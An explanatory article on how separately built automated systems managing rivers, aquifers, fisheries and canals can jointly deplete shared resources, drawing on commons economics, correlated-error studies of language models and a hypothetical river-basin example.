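# Interaction effects among automated systems that manage water, food and ecosystems

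## Separate automated systems on linked resources

Software now helps manage much of the supply of water and food. It times irrigation, schedules turbines at dams, runs city pumps and orders crops. An *automated decision system* is any software that chooses or recommends actions on a resource, from a fixed sprinkler timer to a learning controller or a program that runs on a large language model. These systems often manage the same water, but they have different owners, who each set their own target and usually run their systems without reference to one another. Research on interaction effects examines how several such systems together affect a resource when their makers designed and tested each one alone.

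### One dry week in a river basin

In a hypothetical basin, a dam releases a steady 10 cubic metres of water per second. Farms downstream take 4 and a city below them takes 3. The remaining 3 flow through a stretch of river where fish need at least 2.

Four parties run software here. The reservoir operator wants enough water in storage for late summer. A separate power company schedules the turbines to earn revenue. It can choose which hours of the day water runs through them but cannot change the day's total. The farms' irrigation controllers keep soil moisture above a set level. The city utility wants full tanks at the lowest pumping cost.

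On Monday the forecast turns hot and dry, and the operator's software reduces the release to 9. By Tuesday the heat has dried the soil, so the irrigation controllers keep their valves open longer and the farms take 5. On Wednesday the turbine scheduler has less water to generate power with, while air conditioners push up the evening price of power. It releases 8 for eighteen hours and 12 for the six hours when power is expensive. On Thursday the city needs 4. Outside the evening peak, only 3 is left after the farms take their share, so the pump software takes all 3 and draws the other 1 from the city's wells.

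The riverbed where the fish live is now dry for eighteen hours a day. The wells also lower the water table that some farms pump from. Those farms need more electricity because they must lift their water further, and if they pump in the evening, they add to the price peak that the turbine scheduler responds to.

| Change | Flow left for the fish if only this change happens | Flow left with the earlier changes also in place |
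|---|---|---|
| Operator cuts the release by 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Farms take 1 more | 2 | 1 |
| Scheduler shifts water to the evening | 2 for 18 hours, 6 for 6 hours | 0 for 18 hours, 4 for 6 hours |
| City takes 1 more | 2 | 0 for 18 hours, 3 for 6 hours, and the wells fall |

The middle column shows what an engineer would see when testing each system against an ordinary week, and all four systems pass. The damage appears only in the right-hand column, which nobody in the basin is responsible for computing.

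The river and the groundwater are each a *common-pool resource*, a stock that many users can draw on, so each user's withdrawal leaves less for the others. They are also *linked resources*, meaning resources whose states affect one another, as river flow, hydropower, irrigation and fish habitat do here. The dry riverbed is an *interaction effect*, an outcome that several systems produce together and that testing each one alone would not reveal. An interaction effect can also be beneficial, as it would have been if the scheduler had happened to release its water when the city's demand peaked.

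An interaction effect differs from a fault. If a soil sensor sticks at "dry" and a controller floods the field, testing the controller would reveal the problem and replacing the sensor would fix it. User error also counts as a fault. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* that many farmers misapply precision-farming tools and put on more nitrogen fertiliser instead of less, a mistake that each farm's own records would show. In deliberate misuse, such as tampering with a flow meter or breaking into a dam's control system, a person is responsible. In the invented basin, all four logs look normal, nothing needs replacing and nobody is to blame. Real events can mix these types, since a fault in one system may set off an interaction among the rest, so the useful test is whether repairing or policing one system would have prevented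 the outcome.

Such effects can arise in three main ways. In joint depletion, each user takes an amount that would be harmless alone, but the total exceeds what the stock can replace. In correlated action, many systems act alike at the same time because they share settings, data, models or a trigger, as the irrigation controllers did when the heat arrived. Effects can also spread between resources when a shortage of one shifts demand to another, as when the city turned to its wells because the river was low.

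### From timers to language-model agents

How likely any of this is depends partly on what kind of software is in charge. A fixed timer opens a valve at six every morning, whatever the state of the soil. An optimiser has a model of the resource and searches for the best plan. In irrigation that model can be one line of bookkeeping, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, write as

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + P_t + I_t - ET_t - D_t$$

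Here $S_t$ is the water in the root zone on day $t$, $P_t$ is rain, $I_t$ is irrigation, $D_t$ is drainage, and $ET_t$ is evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants lose to the air. Using a weather forecast, the optimiser tries different values of $I_t$ and picks the cheapest one that keeps the crop out of stress. A learned controller relies mainly on a policy acquired from data or by trial and reward, often in a simulator, rather than on explicit search.

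A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions. *Agricultural AI Agents* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such agents from older software by how each organises a task. An irrigation controller may use AI to predict soil moisture and then open valves by preset rules. An agent should also interpret the goal, look up relevant knowledge, choose its tools, coordinate the equipment, check the result and update the record.

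The irrigation agent that Liu and colleagues built shows how much ordinary engineering can surround the language model. Each day the model proposes a depth of water. A simulator computes what that depth would do to the soil, and the model may revise its proposal in the light of the numbers. A fixed procedure then assembles a short list of candidates around the proposal, including no irrigation at all, and picks the one with the fewest violations of the physical limits and, among equals, the lowest cost. A final check caps the dose at

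$$I_t^{\max} = \max(0,\; FC - S_t - \hat{P}_{t+1})$$

where $FC$ is field capacity, the most water the soil can hold against drainage, and $\hat{P}_{t+1}$ is the rain that the soil should retain. The language model cannot raise this cap. On past field data from Michigan, Texas and Colorado the agent used about 51% less water than a replay of the historical schedule. No actual field received water on its instructions.

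These safeguards are sensible, but they all concern a single field. The agent's inputs cover the soil, crop and weather, but not the river level or neighbours' pumping. A thousand copies could each stay below $I_t^{\max}$ on a hot day and still empty the river together, because the cap applies to each field separately and doesn't limit their total water use. This limitation comes from how narrowly the designers defined the problem, and older optimisers that plan field by field share it.

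Automated systems also differ in whether they act or only advise. *Integrating agentic artificial intelligence into pasture-based dairy systems* describes a scale of agency from fully manual work to full autonomy. A system's place on that scale depends little on its sophistication. A simple timer controls its valve directly, while a complex model may only send a farmer a weekly message. People can delay, adjust or refuse advice, and these differences in response can disrupt the synchrony that direct control would produce. This protection weakens as more people follow the advice exactly.

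### How far automation has gone

According to USDA NASS (2024), the statistics service of the US Department of Agriculture, 212,714 farms in the United States irrigated with 81.0 million acre-feet of water in 2023 (about 100 cubic kilometres), and 54% of it came from wells. Much of the decision-making relies little on digital tools. The USDA NASS survey form for that year lists soil sensors and computer simulation models among the ways to decide when to irrigate, along with the feel of the soil, a personal calendar and "when neighbors begin to irrigate", which correlates farmers' actions without any software.

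Penn State Extension's *2023 agriculture irrigation and water management survey* summary reports that 130 of the 2,362 Pennsylvania farms that responded (5.5%) used soil moisture sensors, while more than half relied on the feel of the soil. Pennsylvania has only 44,057 irrigated acres, so its farms' practices may be a poor guide to those in dry western states, where mistakes have worse consequences.

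Water utilities are also at an early stage, though the figures come from parties with something to sell. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater*, a 2026 benchmark with input from more than 100 professionals, reports that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, a post by the equipment maker Xylem, cites a Bluefield Research count of 107 utility-led AI projects across five world regions in 2025. The two figures are compatible because a utility can run a pilot for years without using AI at scale. The American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" AI. It also finds that many operate near the limits of their supply, which leaves them little spare capacity if a neighbouring system behaves unexpectedly. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, written by six water-sector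 authors and published in Water Online in September 2026, finds some truth in both the enthusiasm and the warnings about connecting AI agents to critical infrastructure, and focuses on what a utility should be doing with generative AI today.

Reservoir operators have automated parts of their work for decades, using rule curves (a target water level for each date) and optimisation models. It is much less clear how many now let a machine-learning model set releases. The extent of automation in fisheries is no clearer. Galaz and colleagues found 1,114 companies developing sensors, robots or AI analysis for farming, forestry and aquaculture, most prominently farming. Their count, drawn from a database of technology companies and investors, is now five years old. It covers the companies building such tools and gives very little indication of how many boats or fish farms depend on them.

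Language-model agents are further from routine use than the amount written about them suggests. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* tested nine agent designs on the process models, machinery workflows and operating records of a working research farm. Over a full season, soybean yields under agents without guidance from human experts were 34% below the expert benchmark. Expert guidance narrowed the gap to 7%. Performance also fell as tasks grew longer, which matters for whole-farm use because managing a season is one long task. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) had a team of agents make the irrigation and fertiliser decisions for a 241-day season, which took 964 calls to a language model per run. It measured yield and total resource use for a single crop. *Agentic AI for smart and sustainable precision agriculture*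 describes its framework as a foundational step and not yet a complete agentic implementation.

The term "multi-agent" can mislead in this literature. Song and colleagues list collaboration among agents as an open problem. The difficulties they name, which are dividing up roles, agreeing on communication protocols and combining results, are those of a team with a common task. The four systems in the invented basin have no common task and no way to communicate with each other, so a solution to teamwork on one farm would not address their problem.

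### The irrigation advice programme in Chile's Maipo basin

The company Kilimo runs an advisory programme in the Maipo basin, which supplies 80% of the water of Santiago, Chile's capital. Kilimo says farming takes about 68% of the available water, while Google's *4 new partnerships to help water stewardship and sustainable farming* puts farming at about 75% of demand. The programme began in 2022 as a partnership with Microsoft, and companies with their own water targets pay for the water that farmers save.

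*Data-driven farming and AI are transforming water management in Chile* (Montes, 2025), published by Microsoft, gives the fullest account. Kilimo collects soil samples, a satellite image of each plot every 60 hours and a three-day weather forecast. It uses these to estimate evapotranspiration and recommend how much to irrigate, so that the available water in the soil stays above 40%, or higher for some crops. Farmers receive weekly, monthly and annual plans, and an agronomist follows up when something looks wrong. The programme also includes newer AI agents, but they answer staff questions about projects and contracts and do not decide on irrigation.

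The farmers make the final decisions and do not always follow the recommendations. One owner told Montes that he follows them about 90% of the time and departs from them when labour is short or a patch of soil looks unusually dry. Another farm manager accepted advice to split a 20-hour irrigation session in two, but delayed the change until after the cherry harvest.

All the savings figures come from Kilimo itself. It reports that its three-year irrigation project on 11 farms saved 60 million cubic feet of water (1.7 million cubic metres), that a separate drip-irrigation scheme saved another 14 million cubic feet, and that users cut their water use by 15–20% on average. Kilimo compares current irrigation with each farm's average over the preceding three years and adjusts for rainfall. Farmers submit the irrigation records and Kilimo checks them on field visits, but both gain from larger savings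 because the farmers earn a payment and Kilimo wins further contracts. Montes mentions no comparison group of similar farms outside the programme. The savings may well be real, since farmers who pay almost nothing for water are likely to overwater, but an independent estimate would be more convincing.

The programme provides limited evidence on interaction effects, for two reasons. First, it is small. Its 1.7 million cubic metres over three years average about 18 litres per second, which would be hard to detect in a river that serves a capital city. Second, it measures water at the farm, so its figures don't show whether a saved litre stays in the river or goes to the next user downstream. Other projects are also under way on the same river, including the repair of a storage reservoir and the lining of an irrigation canal, both supported by Google. Lining a canal reduces seepage, and in many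 places seepage feeds the groundwater that someone else pumps. Finding out whether that happens in the Maipo would require measurements across the whole basin.

### Whether such harm is on record

The deployments, trials and surveys above include no documented case of interacting AI systems harming a water supply, food production or an ecosystem. Direct records of such harm are scarce in general. Galaz and colleagues, who wrote specifically about risks from networked interactions, say these risks could emerge as the technology spreads.

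The scarcity is only weak evidence of safety, because so few systems are in direct control that there has been little opportunity for harm. The trials with language-model agents score one farm or one crop at a time, so they would miss an interaction effect. If the dry week happened in a real basin, the record would probably show a drought, some dead fish and four systems working normally, without identifying an interaction between the systems as a cause.

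## How separate users exhaust a shared stock in theory

Economists explained how separate users deplete a shared stock long before anyone automated irrigation, mostly by modeling fisheries. Their models assume only a stock that replenishes itself at a limited rate and several users who each decide how much to take. Depletion in these models requires neither faults nor malice. Some rivers and aquifers fit the assumptions badly, though.

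### A stock that regrows

The standard model follows a stock from one round to the next, where a round can be a day, a season or a year:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + rS_t\left(1-\frac{S_t}{K}\right) - W_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the start of round $t$ and $W_t$ is the total the users withdraw in that round. $K$ is the capacity, the level at which an untouched stock settles, and $r$ is the growth rate when the stock is small. The middle term is the regrowth, which is small both when the stock is nearly empty, because few fish are left to breed, and when it is nearly full, because the fish compete for food and space.

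Regrowth therefore peaks in between, at $S = K/2$, where its slope, $r(1-2S/K)$, is zero. Regrowth at that level is $rK/4$. This is the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest withdrawal per round that the stock can replace indefinitely. The *demand ratio* is total demand divided by this yield. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe pressure on a shared electricity reserve. If demand is fixed and the ratio is above 1, the stock runs out from any starting level.

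If $K = 1000$ and $r = 0.4$, the maximum sustainable yield is 100. One automated system withdraws 22 a round. The stock falls from 1000 to about 942, where regrowth also equals 22, and stays there. An engineer testing this system would see a small dip and then a flat line. The next case adds identical copies of the system.

| Systems taking 22 each | Demand ratio | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|
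| 1 | 0.22 | 942 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 874 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 792 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 673 |
| 5 | 1.10 | empty |

Five systems withdraw 110 a round, which is more than the stock can regrow at any level, so the stock eventually runs out. A tester who extrapolated from the first four systems might instead guess that the fifth would leave a stock of around 500, even though the drops get larger with each addition.

| Rounds | Stock at the end of each round | Loss over the five rounds |
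|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 890, 819, 768, 730, 699 | 301 |
| 6–10 | 673, 651, 632, 615, 600 | 99 |
| 11–15 | 586, 573, 561, 549, 538 | 61 |
| 16–20 | 528, 517, 507, 497, 487 | 51 |
| 21–25 | 477, 467, 456, 446, 434 | 53 |
| 26–30 | 423, 410, 397, 383, 367 | 67 |
| 31–35 | 350, 331, 310, 285, 257 | 110 |
| 36–40 | 223, 183, 133, 69, 0 | 257 |

The stock declines most slowly around half capacity, where regrowth peaks. Regrowth then replaces 100 of the 110 taken each round, so the stock loses only 10, and an observer might conclude that it was stabilizing. Below half capacity, each loss also reduces the next round's regrowth, which makes the next loss bigger. In round 40, the remaining stock and its regrowth total 94, less than the 110 that the five systems try to take.

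The stock can also fall too low to recover without further cuts in withdrawals. When four systems withdraw a total of 88, regrowth matches that amount at two stock levels, 673 and 327. Between these levels the stock climbs back towards 673, and below 327 it keeps falling. If one of the five systems shut down after round 32, with the stock at 331, the other four could continue indefinitely. If it shut down a round later, at 310, the other four would exhaust the stock. Four systems could also exhaust it after a single bad drought that pushed it below 327, even if their withdrawals would not normally be considered excessive. Whether monitoring could detect such a decline in time is a question for the statistics of early-warning signals.

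This pattern occurs in stocks that reproduce, which water does not. Rain refills an aquifer at roughly the same rate whether it is full or half empty, so with a recharge of 100 and withdrawals of 110, the level would drop by 10 every round for a hundred rounds, with no plateau and no late acceleration. As with a stock that reproduces, the aquifer shrinks when total withdrawals exceed replenishment. *Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory* (Huang, Janovsky and colleagues, 2016) puts recharge of the Ogallala aquifer, under the American Great Plains, at 15% of current pumping, so the ratio of demand to recharge is nearly 7.

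### Open access and the single owner

The five systems above were a fixed group with fixed demands. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon considered what happens when anyone may join. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries arose because the sea yields no *economic rent*, or surplus of revenue over cost. He had seen something similar on Prince Edward Island. His 1952 report described a lobster fishery there whose landings had not risen for years while the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*).

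His explanation concerns *open access*, where each user draws on a stock and no rule limits the total. A fisherman deciding whether to join looks at the average catch per boat. But part of the new boat's catch would otherwise have gone to other boats, so it adds less to the total than it catches. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just pays for a boat, which leaves no surplus. A single owner of the whole fishery would stop adding boats much earlier, when one more would add less to the total catch than it costs.

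The stock from the worked example shows the size of the difference. Suppose each boat catches 1% of the stock per round, and running it costs the price of 2 units of catch. With $E$ boats, the stock settles at $1000 - 25E$ and the total catch is $10E - E^2/4$.

| | Boats | Stock | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner maximising profit | 16 | 600 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
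| Largest possible catch | 20 | 500 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Under open access, twice as many boats fish as under a single owner, and together they land a third less fish. The owner keeps the stock above the level that gives the maximum yield, purely out of self-interest, because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch.

The example uses a later version of Gordon's model. Parent and colleagues show that Gordon's equations were static and that the biologist Milner Schaefer added the population dynamics three years later. Gordon had hoped that managers would use his model, but he conceded in 1955 that it was not yet practical because it required estimates of the unfished population and of how strongly catches reduced it. Calculating a demand ratio for a real fishery today requires much the same two estimates.

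In this model, open access reduces the stock to 200 but does not empty it, because boats lose money and leave as fish become scarce. This happens only if scarcity raises the cost of taking more. It does for a deep well, where pumping uses more electricity with every metre the water level falls, but much less for an intake on a canal. A controller that must meet a fixed demand, and whose objective ignores cost, keeps taking as the stock shrinks, which is why the five systems in the earlier example emptied their shared stock.

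### Users who plan ahead

The fishermen in Gordon's model ignore the future. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) tests whether foresight would fix the problem, using a model in which each of two users considers both the future of the stock and the other's actions. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) solves this model step by step, and the same steps work for any number of equal users.

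The stock now grows by a simpler rule:

$$S_{t+1} = (S_t - W_t)^a$$

The exponent $a$ lies between 0 and 1. An untouched stock settles at 1, so every quantity is a fraction of that natural level. Each user values a withdrawal of $c$ at $\log c$, so an extra unit matters most to a user who has little. The discount factor $b$ is the weight a user gives to the next round relative to this one. At $b = 0.95$, a benefit counts for 95% of its present value if it arrives one round from now and about 90% if it arrives in two. The users don't compete on price, so they affect one another only through the stock.

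A single owner's best plan is to leave the fraction $ab$ of the stock every round. With $n$ users, suppose that each takes the same share $\lambda$. The other $n-1$ users then take $(n-1)\lambda$, and the best any one user can do is to treat what they leave over as a private stock and leave the fraction $ab$ of that:

$$1 - n\lambda = ab\,\bigl(1-(n-1)\lambda\bigr)$$

Solving for $\lambda$ gives the share of the stock that survives each round:

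$$1 - n\lambda = \frac{ab}{n-(n-1)ab}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.95$, the results are as follows.

| Users | Share of the stock left each round | Long-run stock | Long-run total withdrawal per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.311 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.083 | 0.076 |

Ten users who all plan perfectly together withdraw less than a third of what one owner would have. Nine of the ten take 83% of the stock between them, so most of whatever the tenth saves will go to the others, and it therefore saves little.

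Greater patience barely helps when ten users share the stock. Even if $b$ rises almost to 1, so that the distant future counts nearly as much as the present, ten users still leave only about 9% of the stock, compared with 50% for a single owner.

In this version the stock never disappears completely, because the growth rule makes small stocks rebound very fast. Amir and Nannerup also work through a stock that multiplies by a constant factor each round. With $b = 0.95$, a stock that grows by between 5.3% and 10.5% a round increases forever under a single owner but shrinks to nothing under two users who react to each other. (The paper prints the two limits in reverse order; the order here follows from its growth equations.) Extending the calculation to ten users shows that any stock that grows by less than about 53% a round dies out.

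Better forecasts and longer planning horizons help each optimiser find its best response to the others, and in this model those best responses cause the entire loss. An engineer therefore can't remove the loss by improving the systems one at a time. Most current irrigation software doesn't yet have this problem. Many single-field planners on one river, such as copies of Liu and colleagues' agent, would behave more like the five fixed systems than like Levhari and Mirman's users.

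### Commitments, threats and the weight of the future

Amir and Nannerup compare fish war users who look at the stock every round and adjust their withdrawals with users who announce a complete schedule of withdrawals at the start and can never revise it. The committed users reach the same efficient outcome as a single owner, without any agreement between them. Because everyone else's withdrawals are fixed in advance, nobody can take the fish that one user leaves behind, so that user keeps the full benefit of saving. When the others can see a larger stock and respond to it, they take some of the fish that user saved.

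Taken at face value, this suggests that giving every controller a live reading of the shared stock could make matters worse, and that binding controllers to published schedules could help. Amir and Nannerup propose such schedules as a form of regulation, but they say the result depends on a stock with no random element and on users who don't influence each other's prices. Rain makes the first condition hard to meet for water, because a schedule fixed in spring will be wrong by August. A fixed schedule also has to take account of the stock and the other users. The five systems that emptied the stock in forty rounds never changed their 22 units, but nobody had chosen that amount with the stock or the other systems in mind.

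Threats can also prevent overfishing. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) allowed the users in the fish war to remember past behaviour, so they can hold back as long as everyone else does and return to heavy fishing if somebody cheats. According to the condition Amir and Nannerup give for this to work, two users with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.95$ can sustain the fully efficient outcome.

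Larger groups find it harder. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, calculated how many equal users a threat can hold together in a fishery with logistic growth, assuming that the others notice cheating after one round. Cooperation survives if

$$N < \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{\pi_0-\pi_*}{\pi_d}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the whole group's profit per round under cooperation, $\pi_*$ is its profit once cooperation has broken down, and $\pi_d$ is what a cheat gains by fishing the stock down in a single round. The cheat keeps the gain while everyone shares the later loss, so temptation grows with the size of the group. In one of his cases, with slow-growing fish that are cheap to catch, the largest stable group is 2 users at a discount factor of 0.90, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. A faster-growing stock roughly doubles these numbers. Unequal costs cut them sharply, and a modest advantage for one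 user can bring the limit down to little more than two. That is tolerable for a few countries sharing a fishing ground. A basin with several hundred irrigators, whose pumps differ in age and depth, is far outside the range.

In a third model, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four equal electricity users share a reserve, and whether they deplete it depends on how much they value future service. Users can cut part of their demand, add their own surplus or fall back on the grid at a higher cost. The researchers computed what purely self-interested users would do. At a demand ratio of 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.90, the reserve averaged 58% below its most productive level over the simulated period. At 0.95 there was no shortfall. The difference between those settings is small in everyday terms, with the weight on future service halving after about 7 rounds in the first case and about 14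 in the second. The calculation searched only constant policies and accepted approximate solutions, so the exact tipping point is unreliable.

This seems to contradict Levhari and Mirman's model, in which patient users still overfish. One likely reason is that the electricity users can't gain from drawing more than they need that night, while the fishermen always gain from catching more. Irrigation falls between the two, since a field of crops can use only so much water but a farmer can plant more fields.

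In software, someone has to choose how much weight to give the future. A reinforcement learner usually has an explicit setting for this, called the discount factor. In a controller that plans seven days ahead, the planning horizon sets the weight implicitly, because the eighth day counts for nothing unless the designer has assigned a value to the water left at the end of the seventh. An engineer may choose the discount factor or the horizon for speed of computation, and so unintentionally determine how heavily the system draws on a shared stock.

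None of these models predicts a single outcome. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that, if the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many stable patterns of behaviour among self-interested users. Some keep the stock close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time, but all lead to overexploitation. With enough users, taking as much as possible as fast as possible is also stable. Only experiments, such as those with language-model agents, can show which pattern real software would fall into.

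### Hardin, Ostrom and what software lacks

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". According to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), his essential idea was that resources held in common, such as oceans, rivers and parklands, are subject to massive degradation. This idea became the most widely accepted explanation of overuse. Gordon had published the economics fourteen years earlier, but Hardin didn't mention him. Hardin's remedies relied on coercion. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay conceptually flawed because Hardin blamed free choice in a finite world, whereas the earlier economists had traced the problem to use rights that exclude nobody.

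That objection matters because "common" can mean two things. A pasture that anyone may graze is open access, while one that a village owns jointly, with rules about who may graze how many animals, is common property. Bishop argues in a co-written article that institutions of this second kind have managed natural resources usefully since before recorded economic history. The models in this section describe users with no rules between them, so they have little bearing on common property.

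Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's evidence that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences) and governance at several levels. Users also need to communicate to agree on rules and change them. Her findings refute the idea that depletion is inevitable, but it may still be likely where monitoring, graduated sanctions and governance at several levels are missing, as they are by default in separately built software.

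Monitoring is missing because a typical controller measures only its own field, tank or turbine. Even a controller that measures the level of the shared stock can detect only that it has fallen, not which user took more than its share. The threats that Cave and Hannesson describe can't work without a record of each user's past withdrawals.

A sanction falls on the program's owner, so it changes what the program does only if the owner adjusts the settings or the designer has written the penalty into the objective. If the penalty is in the objective, a small first fine may fail as a warning, because an optimiser will take the extra water whenever it is worth more than the fine.

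Two controllers from different manufacturers usually have no way to communicate and no reason to do so. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues deliberately reproduced this condition in their experiment by giving their language-model agents no means of communication, trading or governance.

The owners can still agree on a shared limit if their software lacks one. Since 2012 Kansas has allowed groups of irrigators to form Local Enhanced Management Areas, in which they accept legally enforceable limits on pumping. Huang and colleagues simulated five neighbouring Kansas farms that each choose between corn, sorghum and wheat to maximise their own profit. Groundwater flows towards whichever farm has pumped its own level lowest, so a farm can't keep the water it saves. Without a shared limit, the simulated farms depleted the aquifer, although they learned to alternate corn, which needs more water, with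 sorghum. With a shared limit, their combined profit rose slightly. Five simulated farms are weak evidence for a whole aquifer, but the limit applied to the total water pumped, so it would work the same way whether a farmer or a program controlled the pumps.

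## How correlated actions and failures spread in theory

In the fishery models, harm comes from the total that users take over many rounds. Automated systems can also do harm when total use is well within supply, if they all draw water in the same hour or all correct the same shortage at once. Failures can spread from one network to another that depends on it. The mathematics of these cases is short, but its inputs are much less certain.

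### Many systems acting at once

Suppose a canal serves $n$ irrigation controllers. Each one's daily demand has a standard deviation of $s$, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. The correlation $c$ between any two controllers is 0 if their demands are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The variance of total demand, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

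$$ns^2 + n(n-1)cs^2 = ns^2\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr)$$

The first term on the left adds up each controller's own variation, and the second adds up the variation each pair shares. When $c$ is 0, high demand on some farms largely offsets low demand on others. Any positive correlation adds an amount that grows roughly with the square of $n$, so in a large enough group it exceeds the first term.

The next table is for 1,000 controllers with $s = 1$ and a canal that can carry 100 units more than their average total demand. It assumes that total demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

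| Correlation | Standard deviation of total demand | Days when demand exceeds the canal's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | 318 | more than 1 in 3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | nearly half |

Each controller behaves the same way in every row, so testing one alone could not show which row applies. Testing two together would help very little, because an engineer would need more than a century of daily records from the pair to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

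If the controllers differ only by chance, $c$ is the share of each one's variation that comes from causes common to all of them. Hot weather is one such cause, and automation adds others. Thousands of timers may have the same factory-set start time, and a supplier may send the same update to all its controllers overnight. Rival suppliers may buy the same weather forecast. Pumps set to minimise cost can all start in the same minute when a cheap night tariff begins. On power grids, identical protection settings have caused many generators to disconnect at once.

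AI agents trained on similar data may converge without collaborating, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Farmers can also act alike without coordinating, for example when they all open their valves on the first hot day, so the paper's claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional is wrong for irrigation. Automation may therefore increase a correlation that already exists, and the table suggests that even a small increase would matter.

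### Shared algorithms

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a uniform crop that one pathogen can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared algorithm can do harm under ordinary conditions, and not only, as the analogy suggests, when something unusual happens.

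In one hiring model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or buys a ranking from a single vendor, then takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than a firm's own. But if both firms buy it, the second firm gets the second name on the same list, with the same mistakes that affected the first firm's choice. If the second firm ranked the candidates itself, it would get a fresh opinion about who is best. Under two conditions, which hold for some standard ways of modelling noisy rankings, there is always a level of vendor accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither bought it. The effect depends on the vendor's advantage in accuracy being modest, because a nearly perfect ranking would lead both firms to nearly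 the best candidates.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare loss from monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither hiring result settles much about water. Farms that all choose the same hour to irrigate can overload a canal, and the hiring models leave out this kind of harm because their two firms hire two people however they choose them.

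Several studies have measured how closely language models' mistakes match. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared agents running on the same model across 50 forecasting questions and found an error correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, which is what the formula $n/(1+(n-1)c)$ gives. For the 1,000 irrigation controllers at $c = 0.1$, the same formula gives about 10, and it would still give about 10 for a million controllers.

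Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have been in the training data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

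These figures describe errors in answering questions, but demand for water depends on many other things. Suppose that forecast errors cause 20% of the variation in each controller's demand, that these errors have a correlation of 0.75, and that the rest of the variation is uncorrelated between controllers. Then $c$ is $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$, and the standard deviation of total demand for 1,000 controllers is 388. The 20% is invented, and a measured value for real irrigation controllers would be more useful here than another comparison of chatbots.

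Designers could deliberately make systems differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models whose predictions conflict in individual cases, so variety need not reduce accuracy. But the models also have to respond differently from one another when that is useful. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had people and language models play games that rewarded either matching or differing. The language models were far better than the people at matching but far worse at differing, which is what users of a crowded canal need to do.

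Using a variety of models can even make overload more likely. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. When the resource was scarce, a mixture of different models overloaded it more often. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that agents built on different models can still herd if they watch and follow one another. A public display of which farms are irrigating could cause such herding among systems that draw from the same river, even if different companies wrote their software.

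### Several controllers correcting the same error

Correlated agents that act on a shared system also change the conditions to which they all respond next, which lets errors compound over time, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues for financial markets. A canal with several automatic gates shows how this works. Each gate's controller reads the same water level once an hour and moves enough water to remove a fraction $k$ of the error, the gap between that level and the target. With $n$ controllers, the error after each step is

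$$e_{t+1} = (1-nk)\,e_t$$

The error shrinks only if $1-nk$ lies between −1 and 1, so $nk$ must be less than 2. Suppose $k = 0.3$ and the water starts 10 centimetres too low. Negative numbers in the table mean the water is too high.

| Controllers | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
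| 6 | 10 | −8 | 6.4 | −5.1 | 4.1 | −3.3 |
| 7 | 10 | −11 | 12.1 | −13.3 | 14.6 | −16.1 |

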